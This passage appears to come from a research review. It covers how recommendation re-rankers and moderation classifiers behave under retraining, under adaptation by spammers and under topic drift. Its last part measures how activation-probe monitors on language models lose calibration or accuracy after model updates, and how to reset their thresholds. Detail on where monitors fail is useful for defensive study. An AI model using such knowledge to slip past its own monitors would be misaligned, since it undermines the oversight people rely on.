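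Their remedy is to add an exploration bonus to the scores of items the system has little data on, so that users see some of them and the base model gets real feedback. In a test on Yelp data with lists of five items, the score for the worst-off provider was 0.386, compared with 0.225 for a similar re-ranker without the bonus, and predicted clicks rose as well. The gains were much smaller on two Amazon datasets, where the combined measure of clicks and fairness improved by about 1% over the best alternative. On data from the game store Steam, the system did worse with the bonus than without it for the first 25 rounds and better afterwards.

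Treating unseen items as unwanted, however, makes a safety wrapper's demotions easier to maintain. Exploration would undo some of this by deliberately showing users suspected harmful posts to find out whether they click. A platform that wants to use exploration to help small creators would have to exclude from it any posts its classifiers have flagged.

### Simulated loops in music recommendation

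*Break the Loop* (Ferraro, Serra and Bauer, 2021) provides the clearest example of absorption. The researchers interviewed nine musicians, who agreed that streaming services should promote women's music, though some urged a gradual change to avoid putting listeners off. The researchers then trained a standard recommender on listening histories from the music site Last.fm. About 25% of the artists it recommended were women, nearly the same share as in users' listening, but on average the first woman appeared at about eighth place in the list and the first man between first and second.

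Their re-ranker moved every male artist down by a fixed number of places. In each of 20 simulated rounds, all users listened to their top ten recommendations, the program added those plays to their histories, and the researchers retrained the model. With a demotion of seven places, the share of women among the recommended artists ended almost two percentage points above their share in the original listening data. With 20 places, it ended more than six points above. Compared with the model without a re-ranker, ranking accuracy fell by an average of 4.9% with the seven-place demotion and 15.0% with the 20-place demotion.

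The re-ranker also moved fewer artists as the rounds went on, because the base model had begun to recommend more women by itself. This is absorption, but the design made it likely because the simulated users accepted every recommendation and the model trained on play counts without correction for exposure.

Bauer and Ferraro found no such trend in a later simulation, *Strategies for Mitigating Artist Gender Bias in Music Recommendation*, which again ran 20 rounds on Last.fm data. They tried several other corrections, including one that alternated women and men and another that moved the highest-ranked woman to first place. Women's share of the recommendations stayed flat under every strategy, though at different levels, and they concluded that no strategy broke the feedback loop.

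Part of this result follows from what the researchers measured. A list that alternates women and men is always half women, whatever the base model has learned, so its flat line can't show whether the model absorbed the correction. The other strategy is more informative because it moves only one artist and the rest of the list still follows the base ranking. Women's share should therefore have risen if the base model had absorbed much of the correction. It didn't, perhaps because moving one artist hardly changes what users hear. Measuring absorption directly would require recording the base model's ranking before the re-ranker alters it.

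Ferraro, Ekstrand and Bauer (2024), in *It's Not You, It's Me*, tested whether simulated users' behaviour affects women artists' exposure. They used a larger Last.fm dataset with 78,021 users, two base models and four kinds of user. The first kind listened to all ten recommendations and the second to a random half. The third worked down the list and might stop after any artist, and the fourth did the same but was 10% more likely to listen to men. The choice of re-ranker affected women's exposure much more than the kind of user did, and moving all men down seven places helped most.

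Exposure changed little over the five rounds. This re-ranker doesn't fix women's share in advance, so the share would have risen if the base model had absorbed the correction. Instead, the re-ranker seems to have made much the same correction each round. Five rounds is short, although the researchers chose that number because the effects in *Break the Loop* had settled by then. Settling that early would fit the archive example, in which the base model absorbs part of the correction early and then stops. One of the two base models gave unstable results, and the researchers could not tell whether it was responding to users or to chance variation in training.

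The choice of base model affects how much a re-ranker has to correct. *Oh, Behave!* (Lesota, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) simulated 100 rounds of retraining, without a re-ranker, on the listening of about 12,000 Last.fm users and tracked the share of music from each user's own country. This local music began at about 18% of listening. After 100 rounds, its share of recommendations was 40% lower with one neural-network model, at about 11%, and 21% lower with another. It did not change significantly with two other models. A re-ranker that guaranteed 18% local music would by then have had to add about seven percentage points to the first model's lists and almost nothing to those of the last two. A company that replaces one type of base model with another could therefore find that an unchanged re-ranker has to alter the lists much more.

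None of these music simulations could have shown push-back from enthusiasts. The simulated users chose artists by their place in the list, at random, or with a slight preference for male artists, and no user particularly liked the artists the re-ranker had moved down. The absence of push-back in the results is therefore weak evidence that it would not happen on a real platform.

### Fair at every step but not in the long run

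A re-ranker can also meet its target every time while the outcome it is meant to improve gets worse. *Long-term Dynamics of Fairness Intervention in Connection Recommender Systems* (Akpinar, Nandy and colleagues, 2022) simulated a 1,000-member social network that suggests people to connect with. A majority group made up 65% of members and a minority group 35%, and majority members started with 30% more connections on average. Members with more connections got higher scores as suggestions, and higher scores brought them more connections. This feedback loop came from the growing network rather than from retraining, since the scoring formula stayed the same throughout.

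Without correction, the majority's lead grew to 60% after 2,500 steps. The researchers then required each list to give both groups exposure in proportion to their size. The rule cut the majority's share of exposure from 75.5% to 66.3%, close to its 65% share of members, but the gap in connections kept growing, though more slowly. Minority members ended with an average of only 2.1 more connections than without the rule.

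The rule controlled only who appeared in the lists. Majority members still asked for suggestions more often, and suggestions made to them or about them led to a connection more often. A stricter rule, which equalized the groups' expected connections within each list, also failed to stop the gap from growing because it did not address how often members asked.

The researchers proved a related result for a simpler model in which members join one at a time and each makes one connection on joining. Under the exposure rule, the minority's share of connections settles at a fixed value that does not depend on the starting network and generally differs from its share of members. Suppose the minority is 35% of members, and a suggestion succeeds 70% of the time within a group and 30% of the time across groups. Their formulas give the minority about 32.2% of connections without the rule and 33.3% with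 it (counting each connection once for each person in it). Even in the long run, the rule closes only about two-fifths of the gap between the minority's share of connections and its share of members.

They also proved that a different rule does reach 35%. It discards some suggestions before anyone sees them, with probabilities that change with the minority's current share of connections. A safety wrapper could face a similar problem. A demotion might keep halving the views that a harmful page gets from recommendations while the page gains followers, who see its posts anyway and whose clicks raise its scores. The page's total audience would then grow even though the demotion met its target throughout.

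### Corrections that follow the base model

Some re-rankers adjust to the base model's current output. Nandy and colleagues replace each item's score with its percentile among the same group's items that users responded to. An item that scores higher than 90% of those items gets 0.9. If a retrained model doubles every score, the percentiles stay the same once the developers recalculate them. The researchers also suggest updating the percentiles between retrainings, since users' behaviour changes. A demotion defined in percentiles would avoid Facebook's problem with fixed cuts to very high scores.

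This keeps the correction at the right strength but does not make the base model learn it. Someone also has to keep the percentiles up to date, because old ones could be badly wrong for a new model's scores.

A newer design depends more closely on one version of the base model. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Post-hoc Provider Fairness Adaptation via Hierarchical Exposure Alignment*, add a small neural network to a trained recommender. The network uses the recommender's numerical representations of users and items to add a learned correction to each score. On three public datasets, it made providers' exposure fairer with little loss of accuracy, and developers can change the fairness target without retraining the recommender. But the recommender stays frozen throughout. Retraining it could change what the numbers in those representations mean, and developers would probably then have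 to retrain the added network too.

### Evidence from live platforms

In *Artist Gender Representation in Music Streaming*, Epps-Darling, Bouyer and Cramer analysed 28 days of listening by 200,000 paying Spotify users in the United States. Users whose algorithmic playlists contained more music by women also played more music by women when they chose it themselves, even after the researchers controlled for age, gender and favourite genre. The whole model explained about 37% of the variation between users. The data don't show whether the recommendations influenced users' choices or the reverse.

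*It's Not You, It's Me* cites this as evidence that recommending more women led people to listen to more women later, but the data don't establish that. The researchers measured recommended listening and self-chosen listening over the same 28 days. Spotify bases its recommendations partly on what people already play, so someone who likes women's music would hear more of it in both. The study also didn't test a re-ranker, but it does make it more plausible that recommendations and people's own choices move together, as the simulations assume.

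The accidental failure of Facebook's demotions is closer to a test of absorption on harmful content. Views rose as a result, so absorption was not complete, but partial absorption would help explain why they rose less than expected.

There are also reasons to expect less absorption for harmful content than for music. The simulations did not make the demoted artists more appealing than the others, whereas Facebook's research suggested that posts close to violating its policies get more engagement than ordinary ones. A base model trained on clicks per view would keep learning that advantage even if very few people saw the posts. The simulations also used recorded labels for gender or country, while a safety wrapper relies on a classifier's predictions, and people change their posts to evade it.

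A platform could measure the effect directly by running the re-ranker for only some users, training a separate base model on each group's clicks, and comparing the two models' rankings before any re-ranking. If the model trained on clicks from re-ranked feeds ranked harmful posts lower than the other model did, that would indicate absorption, and if it ranked them higher, that would indicate push-back. The test would expose users without the re-ranker to more harm, but Facebook has already switched off safety measures for some users in an experiment, so the extra step would be to train models on the resulting data.

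## Moderation classifiers and the people who adapt to them

The simulated listeners in the music studies had no stake in what the re-ranker did. On a real platform, people whose posts a classifier blocks want others to see those posts, and many adapt. Moderation therefore resembles a repeated game in which the platform trains and deploys a classifier, posters find out what gets through and adjust, and the platform retrains the classifier on the posts it now receives. The ranking model also matters because it determines how much reach a post gains by passing.

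### The spam game

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) gave an early formal account of this game, using email spam. It studied naive Bayes, then the standard type of spam filter. The filter weights each word by how much more common it is in spam than in ordinary mail, adds up the weights and blocks the message if the total is too high. In the paper's model, the spammer looks for the cheapest changes that bring the total below the threshold, and makes them only if they cost less than getting through is worth.

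The researchers tested the filter on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. The filter missed 94 of the unaltered spam messages. When simulated spammers could add up to 20 words to each message, it missed all 481.

They then built a filter that accounts for the spammer's changes. For each message, it estimates the chance that a spammer altered a different message to produce it. This filter missed only 93 of the altered messages and blocked no legitimate ones, whereas the ordinary filter had blocked two. When the spammers replaced words with synonyms instead, the ordinary filter missed 408 messages and the new one missed 164.

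These recoveries generously assume that each side knows the other's costs and methods. Even so, when the researchers ran more rounds, the game never settled, and the filter's performance alternated between two levels. Spammers added words typical of ordinary mail, and the retrained filter learned that those words were now common in spam. The spammers then dropped them, so the next filter again treated them as signs of ordinary mail.

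### Paying to pass

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) extended the idea to any decision in which people can change what the classifier sees. In one example, a school admits children partly by the number of books at home, because that number predicts success. Parents who learn of the rule can buy books that nobody reads. In the formal game, an institution publishes a classifier, and people then change their data if the gain outweighs the effort or expense. The institution can plan for this when it chooses the classifier.

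For example, a platform might give every new account a trust score out of 100 and recommend posts only from accounts at or above a threshold. Suppose honest accounts start at 50 or more, spam accounts start lower, and being recommended is worth the effort of raising a score by up to ten points. A threshold of 50 lets in spam accounts that start at 40 or more. A threshold of 60 admits exactly the accounts that started at 50 or more, but honest users who started between 50 and 60 must work for something they already deserved. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) describes this burden in a similar example.

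The right threshold depends on how much people gain by passing the classifier, and retraining the base system can change that. If a new ranking model doubles the reach of recommended posts, people might be willing to raise their scores by 20 points. Spam accounts that start at 40 can then reach 60, and a threshold that used to classify every account correctly now lets them through, even though the classifier hasn't changed.

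Hardt and colleagues proved that an efficient method can get close to the best possible accuracy when costs have a simple structure, as they do in this example. For costs in general, even approximating the best classifier is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on all large cases. The researchers also tested their approach on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. It beat a standard classifier even when spammers adapted only a little and the cost estimates were inaccurate.

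Platforms often keep their classifiers secret to make adaptation harder. Hardt and colleagues doubt that this is reliable, since details leak and outsiders can learn a lot from the decisions. Secrecy can also hurt honest users. If the people in the example wrongly believe that the threshold is 58, those who started lower will stop at 58, and the platform will reject every honest account that began below 60. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) shows more generally that small errors in people's guesses about the rule can cause very large errors in a classifier designed for people who know it.

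### When repeated retraining settles down

In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues asked what happens when an institution keeps retraining its model. They call a prediction performative if it changes what it predicts. A bank that expects a customer to default may charge more interest, which makes default more likely. A spam classifier is performative because spammers respond to it. Strategic classification is a special case of the theory.

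A model is stable if retraining it on the data that result from its own use gives the same model back. Whether repeated retraining leads to a stable model depends on three quantities:

- The sensitivity, ε, is how far the data can shift for a given change in the model.
- The strong convexity, γ, describes the loss, which is the measure of error that training minimizes. Plotted against the model's settings, the loss forms a valley, and γ is the least sharply that the valley curves. A sharply curved valley holds the best setting in place when the data shift.
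- The smoothness, β, is the most that the slope of the loss can change for a given change in the settings or the data.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ / β

Each retraining then multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ, which is less than one.

A toy spam filter shows what happens below and above the limit. The filter estimates how many posts a typical spam account makes per day and looks for accounts near that number. Spammers move away from the estimate, so when it rises by one post, they make ε fewer. Each retraining sets the estimate to the spammers' latest average. With squared-error loss, γ and β are equal, so the limit on ε is 1. In both columns below, the stable estimate is 40 and the platform's first estimate is 44.

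| Retrainings so far | Estimate when ε is 0.5 | Estimate when ε is 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44 | 44 |
| 1 | 38 | 34 |
| 2 | 41 | 49 |
| 3 | 39.5 | 26.5 |
| 4 | 40.25 | 60.25 |

The error halves with each retraining if ε is 0.5 but grows by half if ε is 1.5. In the second case, retraining more often only makes the swings come faster.

The condition can't be loosened in general, because Perdomo and colleagues constructed cases at or above the limit in which retraining fails to converge. Particular systems may still converge there. In a simulation using data on 18,357 loan applicants, who could alter three of their ten recorded characteristics, retraining converged within a few rounds when sensitivity was low and never converged when it was high.

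Real moderation doesn't fit the theorem neatly, because a tiny change in a post's score can move it across a threshold, so posters' behaviour may jump instead of shifting gradually. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that such jumps are common where people act on thresholds, and that a stable model may not exist when they occur. For example, a platform might turn on a strict filter whenever its model predicts that at least half of posts will be spam. The spammers leave, the next model trains on clean data and predicts no spam, the platform turns the filter off, and the spammers return.

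Modern classifiers are also neural networks, whose loss is generally not convex in the network's settings. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) replaces the requirement of convexity in the settings with convexity in the model's predictions, and it uses a different definition of sensitivity.

The theorem also assumes that people always respond to the same classifier in the same way. Retraining the ranking model can break this assumption, because it changes how much people gain by passing the classifier. A classifier that had settled may have to settle at a different point after every major ranking update.

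### A stable classifier can still miss most of the harm

Stability means only that the classifier fits the posts it now receives. Suppose 5% of posts are spam, and spammers can make their posts look exactly like everyone else's without giving anything up. The best prediction is then a 5% chance of spam for every post. A filter that blocks posts with at least a 50% chance of being spam blocks none of them, so its recall is zero. The classifier is still stable, because retraining it on these posts changes nothing.

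Perdomo and colleagues showed that, if the loss is strongly convex and doesn't change too abruptly with the data, a stable model lies close to the one with the smallest loss after everyone has responded, provided sensitivity is low. But in the spam example no classifier could do better, so the platform would need new information, such as an account's age, or a ranking model that rewards spam less.

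### Drift in topics and vocabulary

Classifiers also become outdated when nobody is trying to evade them. News events bring new topics, and words change their meaning. "Gammon", for instance, used to refer only to ham but is now also a British insult. This drift would happen even without the classifier, whereas people adapt in response to what it blocks. The difference matters for retraining, because fresh data can correct for drift without causing more of it.

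Dalvi and colleagues made a direct but rough comparison between switching to a different collection of emails and facing deliberate evasion. Their filters did only slightly worse when trained on one collection and tested on another, whereas deliberate changes by simulated spammers had completely defeated the ordinary filter.

The cleanest measurements of drift come from data in which posters had little reason to adapt to a classifier. *No Time Like the Present* (Justen, Müller and Niemann, 2022) used 256,173 comments submitted to a German newspaper, where human moderators checked every comment. The researchers trained one classifier on comments from November 2018 to November 2019 and tested it on each month up to June 2020. They trained a second on the same number of comments, drawn from the whole period including the test months. They scored both with F1, which combines the share of abusive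 comments a classifier catches with the share of its flagged comments that are abusive. Over eight months, the first classifier's score fell from 65.5 to 47.3 out of 100, with a sharp drop as the pandemic began, and the second's fell from 69.3 to 57.2.

Training on newer data therefore added about four points at the start and ten at the end. Most of the decline still occurred, perhaps because only a third of the second classifier's training comments came from the test months. Recall fell less than F1, dropping from 66% to 61% for the older classifier. Justen and colleagues also cite an Italian study by Florio and colleagues in which two hate-speech classifiers lost 23 and 28 points of F1 within six months.

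Other data show much less decline. *Examining Temporal Bias in Abusive Language Detection* (Jin, Mu and colleagues, 2023) splits five datasets in two ways. In the random split, the training and test posts come from the same period. In the chronological split, the classifier is trained on the earliest 70% of posts and tested on the latest 15%. The table gives the F1 scores of a neural language model trained on each dataset.

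| Dataset | Time covered | Random split | Chronological split |
|---|---|---|---|
| English tweets, racism and sexism | 33 months | 83.3 | 66.3 |
| Italian tweets, hate speech | 26 months | 74.9 | 65.1 |
| Spanish tweets, hate speech | 10 months | 73.4 | 72.7 |
| English tweets, general abuse | 10 days | 88.5 | 88.0 |
| Chinese posts, sexism | 8 years | 77.5 | 76.8 |

The Chinese classifier lost less than one point over the longest period. Jin and colleagues suggest that the topics in this dataset may have changed less because it covers only sexism, but the way its creators collected it may also explain the result. In the first dataset, a general-purpose language model not trained on any of these tweets scored seven points higher on the later ones than on the random sample. The later tweets were therefore not harder in themselves, which suggests that outdated training data caused the 17-point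 loss.

The newer *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 language models on Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022. GPT-4o's F1 on hateful posts fell from 76 to 60, but the hateful share of the sample also appears to have fallen, from about half to about 30%. This estimate comes from one small model that never correctly flagged a hateful post, using its scores on the other posts. When hateful posts become rarer, false alarms make up more of what a classifier flags, so F1 falls even if the classifier is as good as before. With its 2017 recall and false-positive rate, GPT-4o would have scored about 64 in 2022, so drift may account for only a few points of the loss. The score of Perspective API, Google's tool for rating toxic comments, went from 49 to 44 with no steady trend.

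The same researchers tested whether unfamiliar words change the models' verdicts. They used 341 pairs of sentences in which the second replaced one word of the first with a recently coined synonym. Six of the 20 models changed their verdict in more than 10% of pairs. GPT-4o did so in 9% and Perspective API in 3%.

Coded insults, which look harmless to outsiders, are a harder case because posters may choose them to avoid moderation. *Evolving Hate Speech Online* (2025) notes that, over time, fixed lists of banned words miss new slurs and flag words that have become harmless. *HALTT* (2026) describes a lexicon that records how the meanings of hateful terms have changed over more than a century. This record could help researchers tell a newly coded use of a word from its ordinary one.

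The largest measured decline is in text-message spam, where drift and adaptation probably both play a part. *SpaLLM-Guard* (2025) tested filters trained on a widely used older dataset. On messages reported between 2020 and 2023, one conventional filter's recall fell from 98% to 7%, while its false-positive rate stayed below 1%. Mixtral, a language model that the researchers trained on the same old data, still caught 81% of the newer spam. When they added five recent spam messages to its instructions, it caught 93%, with a false-positive rate of 0.5%. The old and new messages came from different collections, so time may not explain the whole difference. Still, the results suggest that a general language model can recover much of the lost recall without full retraining.

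### Machine-generated text

Many people now write with language models that developers keep retraining, so the text that reaches a classifier can change even if the person posting it does nothing differently.

*Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Nakajima and Mizuno, 2026) isolates the effect of changing the generator while the classifier stays fixed, although its classifiers detect machine writing rather than harm. Nakajima and Mizuno had 23 versions of language models from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba rewrite 4,000 scientific abstracts. They then set each classifier's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 1% of abstracts written by people.

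Detectors trained only on a company's earlier models caught more than 85% of the rewrites for 18 of the 20 versions that had predecessors. They caught only 26.6% for GPT-5 and 3.8% for Meta's Muse-Glimmer, the two versions whose vocabulary differed most from that of their nearest predecessor. A detector trained on the new version itself typically caught 99.9%.

Detectors stayed effective much longer for some companies' models than for others. One trained only on GPT-4 caught at most 0.6% of rewrites from GPT-5 and later OpenAI models, while one trained only on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 still caught 86% of rewrites from Qwen3.8. Elapsed time is therefore a poor predictor of when a detector will fail, and the difference in vocabulary is a better one.

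Retraining on the newest model alone isn't enough either, because people keep using old ones. Detectors trained on OpenAI's three latest models caught almost none of GPT-4's rewrites. Running all 23 detectors together caught nearly all the rewrites but wrongly flagged 12% of human abstracts. A single detector trained on a mixture of all the versions wrongly flagged only 0.8% but missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites.

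Studies of other machine text also find that detection depends more on how closely the text resembles the detector's training data than on how new the generator is. In *LLMTrace* (2025), detectors did somewhat better on newer generators, apparently because the detectors' training data contained more text from similar models. *WaveDetect* (2026) compares detectors across successive versions of the same language models. The AUROC of one detector, RADAR, changed by at most 0.08 in each of four model families, while another detector's changed by 0.55 in one family. However, RADAR was only modestly accurate, with an average AUROC below 0.8 in every family.

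*Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content* (2026) finds that detectors with near-perfect scores on their own datasets did much worse on posts from real automated accounts. Detectors trained on more realistic imitations of those posts did better. The gap existed from the start, so a platform that tests a detector only on the detector's own dataset could later mistake this poor fit for a decline in performance.

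### What adaptation costs posters

A post changed to get past a classifier may do less harm than the original would have. Hardt and colleagues point out that spammers who get a message through by removing its link to malware defeat the message's purpose. Groups that escaped Facebook's penalty for repeat offenders by deleting a post also stopped that post from reaching more people.

The leak rate does not measure how many people the leaked messages persuade. Suppose a filter stops 950 of 1,000 spam messages, and the spammers then rewrite them so that all 1,000 get through, but each rewritten message persuades a tenth as many people. The leak rate has risen twentyfold, while the number of people persuaded has only doubled.

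How much reach people lose by toning down a post until it passes the classifier depends partly on the ranking model. If posts just inside the rules attract extra engagement, as Facebook's research suggested, these people may lose very little reach, or even gain some. None of these drift studies measured reach, but a platform could do so by comparing the views of edited posts with those of similar posts from before it introduced the classifier. Repeating the comparison after each ranking update would show whether people were losing less reach by adapting.

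## Fixed classifiers reading an updated model

A classifier can become less accurate when a company updates its language model but leaves the classifier unchanged, even if nobody is trying to get past the classifier the way spammers do. The company may have fine-tuned the model (trained it further on a smaller set of examples), compressed it to make it cheaper to run, or replaced it with a newer version. Rewarding the model for passing the classifier is a separate problem, and none of these updates needs to involve it.

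### Why probes depend on the model version

An activation probe is the wrapper most exposed to such updates, because its inputs are the model's internal numbers, or activations. Training keeps the activations useful to the model's later layers, but it doesn't fix what each one represents. Suppose a probe doubles the first of two activations, subtracts the second and flags a prompt if the result is 5 or more. A harmful prompt with activations of 4 and 1 scores 7, so the probe flags it. An update could swap the two activations and adjust the later layers to match, and the model would answer every prompt exactly as before. The probe would now give the same prompt a score of −2 and not flag it.

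Real updates are rarely this drastic, since developers often start from the existing weights and change them gradually. But a probe adds up thousands of activations, so small changes in many of them can greatly change its scores.

A text classifier doesn't have this problem, because it gives a text the same score whichever model wrote it. If the classifier screens only users' prompts, a model update doesn't change its inputs unless users change what they ask for. If it screens the model's answers, an update affects it only by changing what the model writes.

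### Stable rankings and drifting thresholds

Shire and Kim measured how model updates change a probe's error rates. They ran 18 tests on 16 updates, each from one public version of a model to another, testing two of the updates twice with different prompts. For each older version, they trained simple probes on 4,000 prompts, half of them harmful, and set the threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts. They then ran the same test prompts through the newer version without changing the probes or the threshold.

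A probe counted as too strict if the share of harmless prompts it flagged at least doubled, and as too lax if that share fell by half or more. In 18 tests, ten probes became too strict, one became too lax and seven stayed between those limits. AUROC moved by no more than 0.0058 in any test. The table shows six of the tests.

| Update | Harmless prompts flagged, as a multiple of the old rate | Recall before | Recall after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
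|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to chat model | 17.4 | 39.6% | 79.1% | 0.917 | 0.911 |
| OLMo-2, base to first chat version | 5.9 | 71.0% | 89.8% | 0.973 | 0.976 |
| Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, base models | 3.2 | 42.0% | 57.0% | 0.916 | 0.916 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base to chat model | 1.6 | 37.1% | 42.7% | 0.909 | 0.913 |
| OLMo-2, last step of chat training | 1.06 | 83.1% | 83.5% | 0.986 | 0.986 |
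| Mistral-7B chat model, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 | 73.8% | 36.5% | 0.978 | 0.973 |

When further training turned Mistral-7B from a base model, which only continues text, into a chat model, the share of harmless prompts that the probe flagged rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. (The table gives a slightly larger multiple because Shire and Kim averaged the ratio over 1,000 random splits of the prompts.) A service that receives a million harmless prompts a day would wrongly flag about 151,000 of them instead of about 10,000. Among 250 prompts that only sound dangerous, such as a question about killing a computer process, a probe at a deeper layer of the same model flagged 5.3% before the update and 48.0% afterwards.

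A probe that becomes too strict also catches more harmful prompts. Recall rose in all ten of these tests, and in the Mistral example the share of harmful prompts the probe missed fell from 60% to 21%. The safety risk comes later, if staff raise the threshold too far or switch the probe off.

The probe that became too lax is more worrying. It missed 64% of harmful prompts, up from 26%, and flagged only about one-eighteenth as many harmless prompts as before, so users would have had no reason to complain. A single case can't show how often updates weaken a probe in this way.

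Some kinds of update may disturb probes more than others. In Shire and Kim's first group of nine tests, which mostly changed a base model into a chat model, the update made the probe too strict in eight. In their second group of nine, which mostly updated a model that was already a chat model, this happened in only two. However, the researchers also formatted the prompts differently in the two groups, so the kind of update may not explain the difference.

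A more controlled comparison used one base model, fine-tuned on different data. After 25 training steps, the flag rate at the worst-affected layer was 1.6 times its target when the data was general instructions and 21 times its target when it was a safety dataset. Longer training did not make either result worse. Each result came from a single training run, but they suggest that an update meant to make a model safer can disturb its probe more than an ordinary update does.

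### How a small shift multiplies false alarms

Simple arithmetic shows how false alarms can multiply while the ranking stays the same. Suppose the scores of harmless prompts follow a normal distribution. A threshold that flags 1% of them lies 2.33 standard deviations above their mean. If an update raises every score by 1.3 standard deviations, the threshold is only 1.03 above the new mean, and

flag rate = 1 − Φ(2.33 − 1.3) = 1 − Φ(1.03) ≈ 15%

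The shift does not change AUROC. If the scores of harmful prompts have the same spread as those of harmless ones, it would also raise recall from 39.6% to about 85%, not far from the 79.1% that Shire and Kim measured for Mistral. A fall of 0.93 standard deviations in the scores would explain the probe that became too lax.

| Change in all scores, in standard deviations | Flag rate with a 1% threshold | Flag rate with a 5% threshold |
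|---|---|---|
| −0.93 | 0.06% | 0.5% |
| 0 | 1% | 5% |
| +0.5 | 3.4% | 12.6% |
| +1.3 | 15% | 36% |

A shift increases the flag rate proportionally more when the threshold is strict. A shift of half a standard deviation multiplies the rate by 3.4 with a 1% threshold and by 2.5 with a 5% threshold. Shire and Kim found a similar pattern: 11 of their 18 probes crossed the limits with a 1% threshold, but only six did with a 5% threshold. A looser threshold doesn't protect users, though, because the same shift adds 2.4 percentage points to the flag rate at 1% and 7.6 at 5%.

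The spread of the scores matters too. If the mean stays the same and the standard deviation grows by half, a threshold set to flag 1% of harmless prompts flags 6%. Shire and Kim tested a model that allows for changes in both the mean and the spread. In their second group, across several layers, its estimate was within a factor of 1.5 of the measured change in 57 of 63 cases. It did less well in the 22 cases where the flag rate had changed substantially, coming that close in 17. A model that allows only for changes in the mean did so in nine. Both models use scores from after the update, so they can explain the change but not forecast it.

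### When the ranking suffers too

Duan (2026) found in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* that updates often damage the ranking itself. The study covers 2,520 combinations of two chat models, four kinds of probe, twelve updates, six layers and five training samples. Some updates were forms of quantization, which stores a model's weights at lower precision to save memory. The others used LoRA, which fine-tunes a model with less compute by training a small set of added weights.

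Quantization did little harm to the probes. Their AUROC fell by 0.05 or more in only 1.9% of 840 tests and never fell below 0.70. After fine-tuning with LoRA, 43% of probes lost at least 0.05, and about one in seven fell below 0.70. The worst results came from fine-tuning a model that was already quantized, where 54% lost at least 0.05. This pattern makes sense because quantization is meant to preserve the model's outputs, while fine-tuning is meant to change them.

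The damage also depended on what the probe detects. Across all the updates, 57% of probes for personal information lost at least 0.05 AUROC, compared with 36% of probes for harmful requests and 8% of probes that distinguish dangerous requests from ones that only sound dangerous. Some of the fine-tuning taught the models to remove personal information, which may have altered the activations that the personal-information probes use. But fine-tuning on refusals had little effect on the probes that distinguish dangerous requests from dangerous-sounding ones, so changing a behaviour doesn't always disable the related probe.

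A small loss of AUROC can hide a larger loss of recall, because AUROC averages over all possible thresholds and a deployed probe uses only one. For the probes that detect harmful requests, the median fall in AUROC was 0.024, while median recall at a 1% false-positive rate fell by ten percentage points.

Shire and Kim saw much smaller changes in AUROC, even in their own LoRA experiments, and could not explain the difference. The choice of layer may partly explain it. Duan gave six layers equal weight, whereas Shire and Kim's main results use the layer that worked best before the update. At other layers, they also measured larger falls, of up to 0.106. Duan also trained probes on at most 700 examples, using only the activations at the last token (a word or part of a word) of each prompt, while Shire and Kim used 3,200 examples and averaged over many tokens.

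The information that a probe needs usually survives an update. New probes that Duan trained on the updated activations recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. The activations still differed between the two kinds of prompt, but the old probes could no longer detect the difference properly.

### Why simulated drift looks so much worse

In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to detect toxic comments from embeddings, the lists of numbers that a language model produces for each comment. They then added random noise to the embeddings rather than updating the model. The classifiers' AUROC fell from between 0.85 and 0.90 to about 0.50, which is no better than guessing.

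The noise was much larger than the paper's description suggests. The paper equates a noise level of 0.02 with about 2% of the embedding's length, or a turn of about one degree. But its formula adds separate noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to each of 896 numbers, in an embedding whose total length is 1. The typical length of the added noise is therefore

0.02 × √896 ≈ 0.60

This change is 60% of the embedding's length, enough to turn the embedding by about 31 degrees. According to the paper's appendix, real updates may behave differently from the simulated ones.

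Fixed classifiers probably stay effective when the model they read is updated. Random noise pushes some comments' scores up and others down, which scrambles the ranking. A real update applies the same new weights to every prompt, and in Shire and Kim's tests the scores mostly moved together. Sahoo and colleagues also report a collapse after adding the same vector to every embedding, which is puzzling because this should move all of a linear classifier's scores by nearly the same amount and leave the ranking almost intact.

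When the classifier's accuracy fell to 52% in the simulation, its average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and it made 72% of its errors with high confidence. A company that monitored only average confidence could miss a failing classifier.

Sahoo and colleagues also concluded that training a model to follow instructions makes its embeddings harder to classify, because toxic and harmless comments overlapped more in the instruction-tuned model. However, that model had four billion parameters and the base model only 0.6 billion, so size or other differences between the models may explain the result. Shire and Kim compared base and chat models of equal size and found that AUROC was slightly higher for new probes trained on the chat models than for probes on the base models.

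### Resetting the threshold

A company first has to notice that a probe's flag rate has changed. Shire and Kim compared several warning signs on 156 combinations of update and layer. A check for large falls in AUROC caught only 1.9% of the cases in which the flag rate had doubled or halved. A count of the stored harmless prompts that now reached the threshold caught 93.6% of those cases and raised a false alarm in 11.4% of the others.

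The company can use the same stored prompts to correct the threshold. It runs them through the updated model and moves the threshold to a score that only 1% of them reach. This requires no new labels because the company already knows the prompts are harmless. Shire and Kim tried this with 1,000 prompts on the nine tests in their first group, and the average flag rate in each test came within 2% of its target.

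The true flag rate after a single reset can differ from this average. With 1,000 prompts, the threshold depends on the tenth-highest score, which varies by chance, so the true flag rate falls between about 0.5% and 1.7% in 95% of resets. With 10,000 prompts, that range narrows to about 0.8% to 1.2%.

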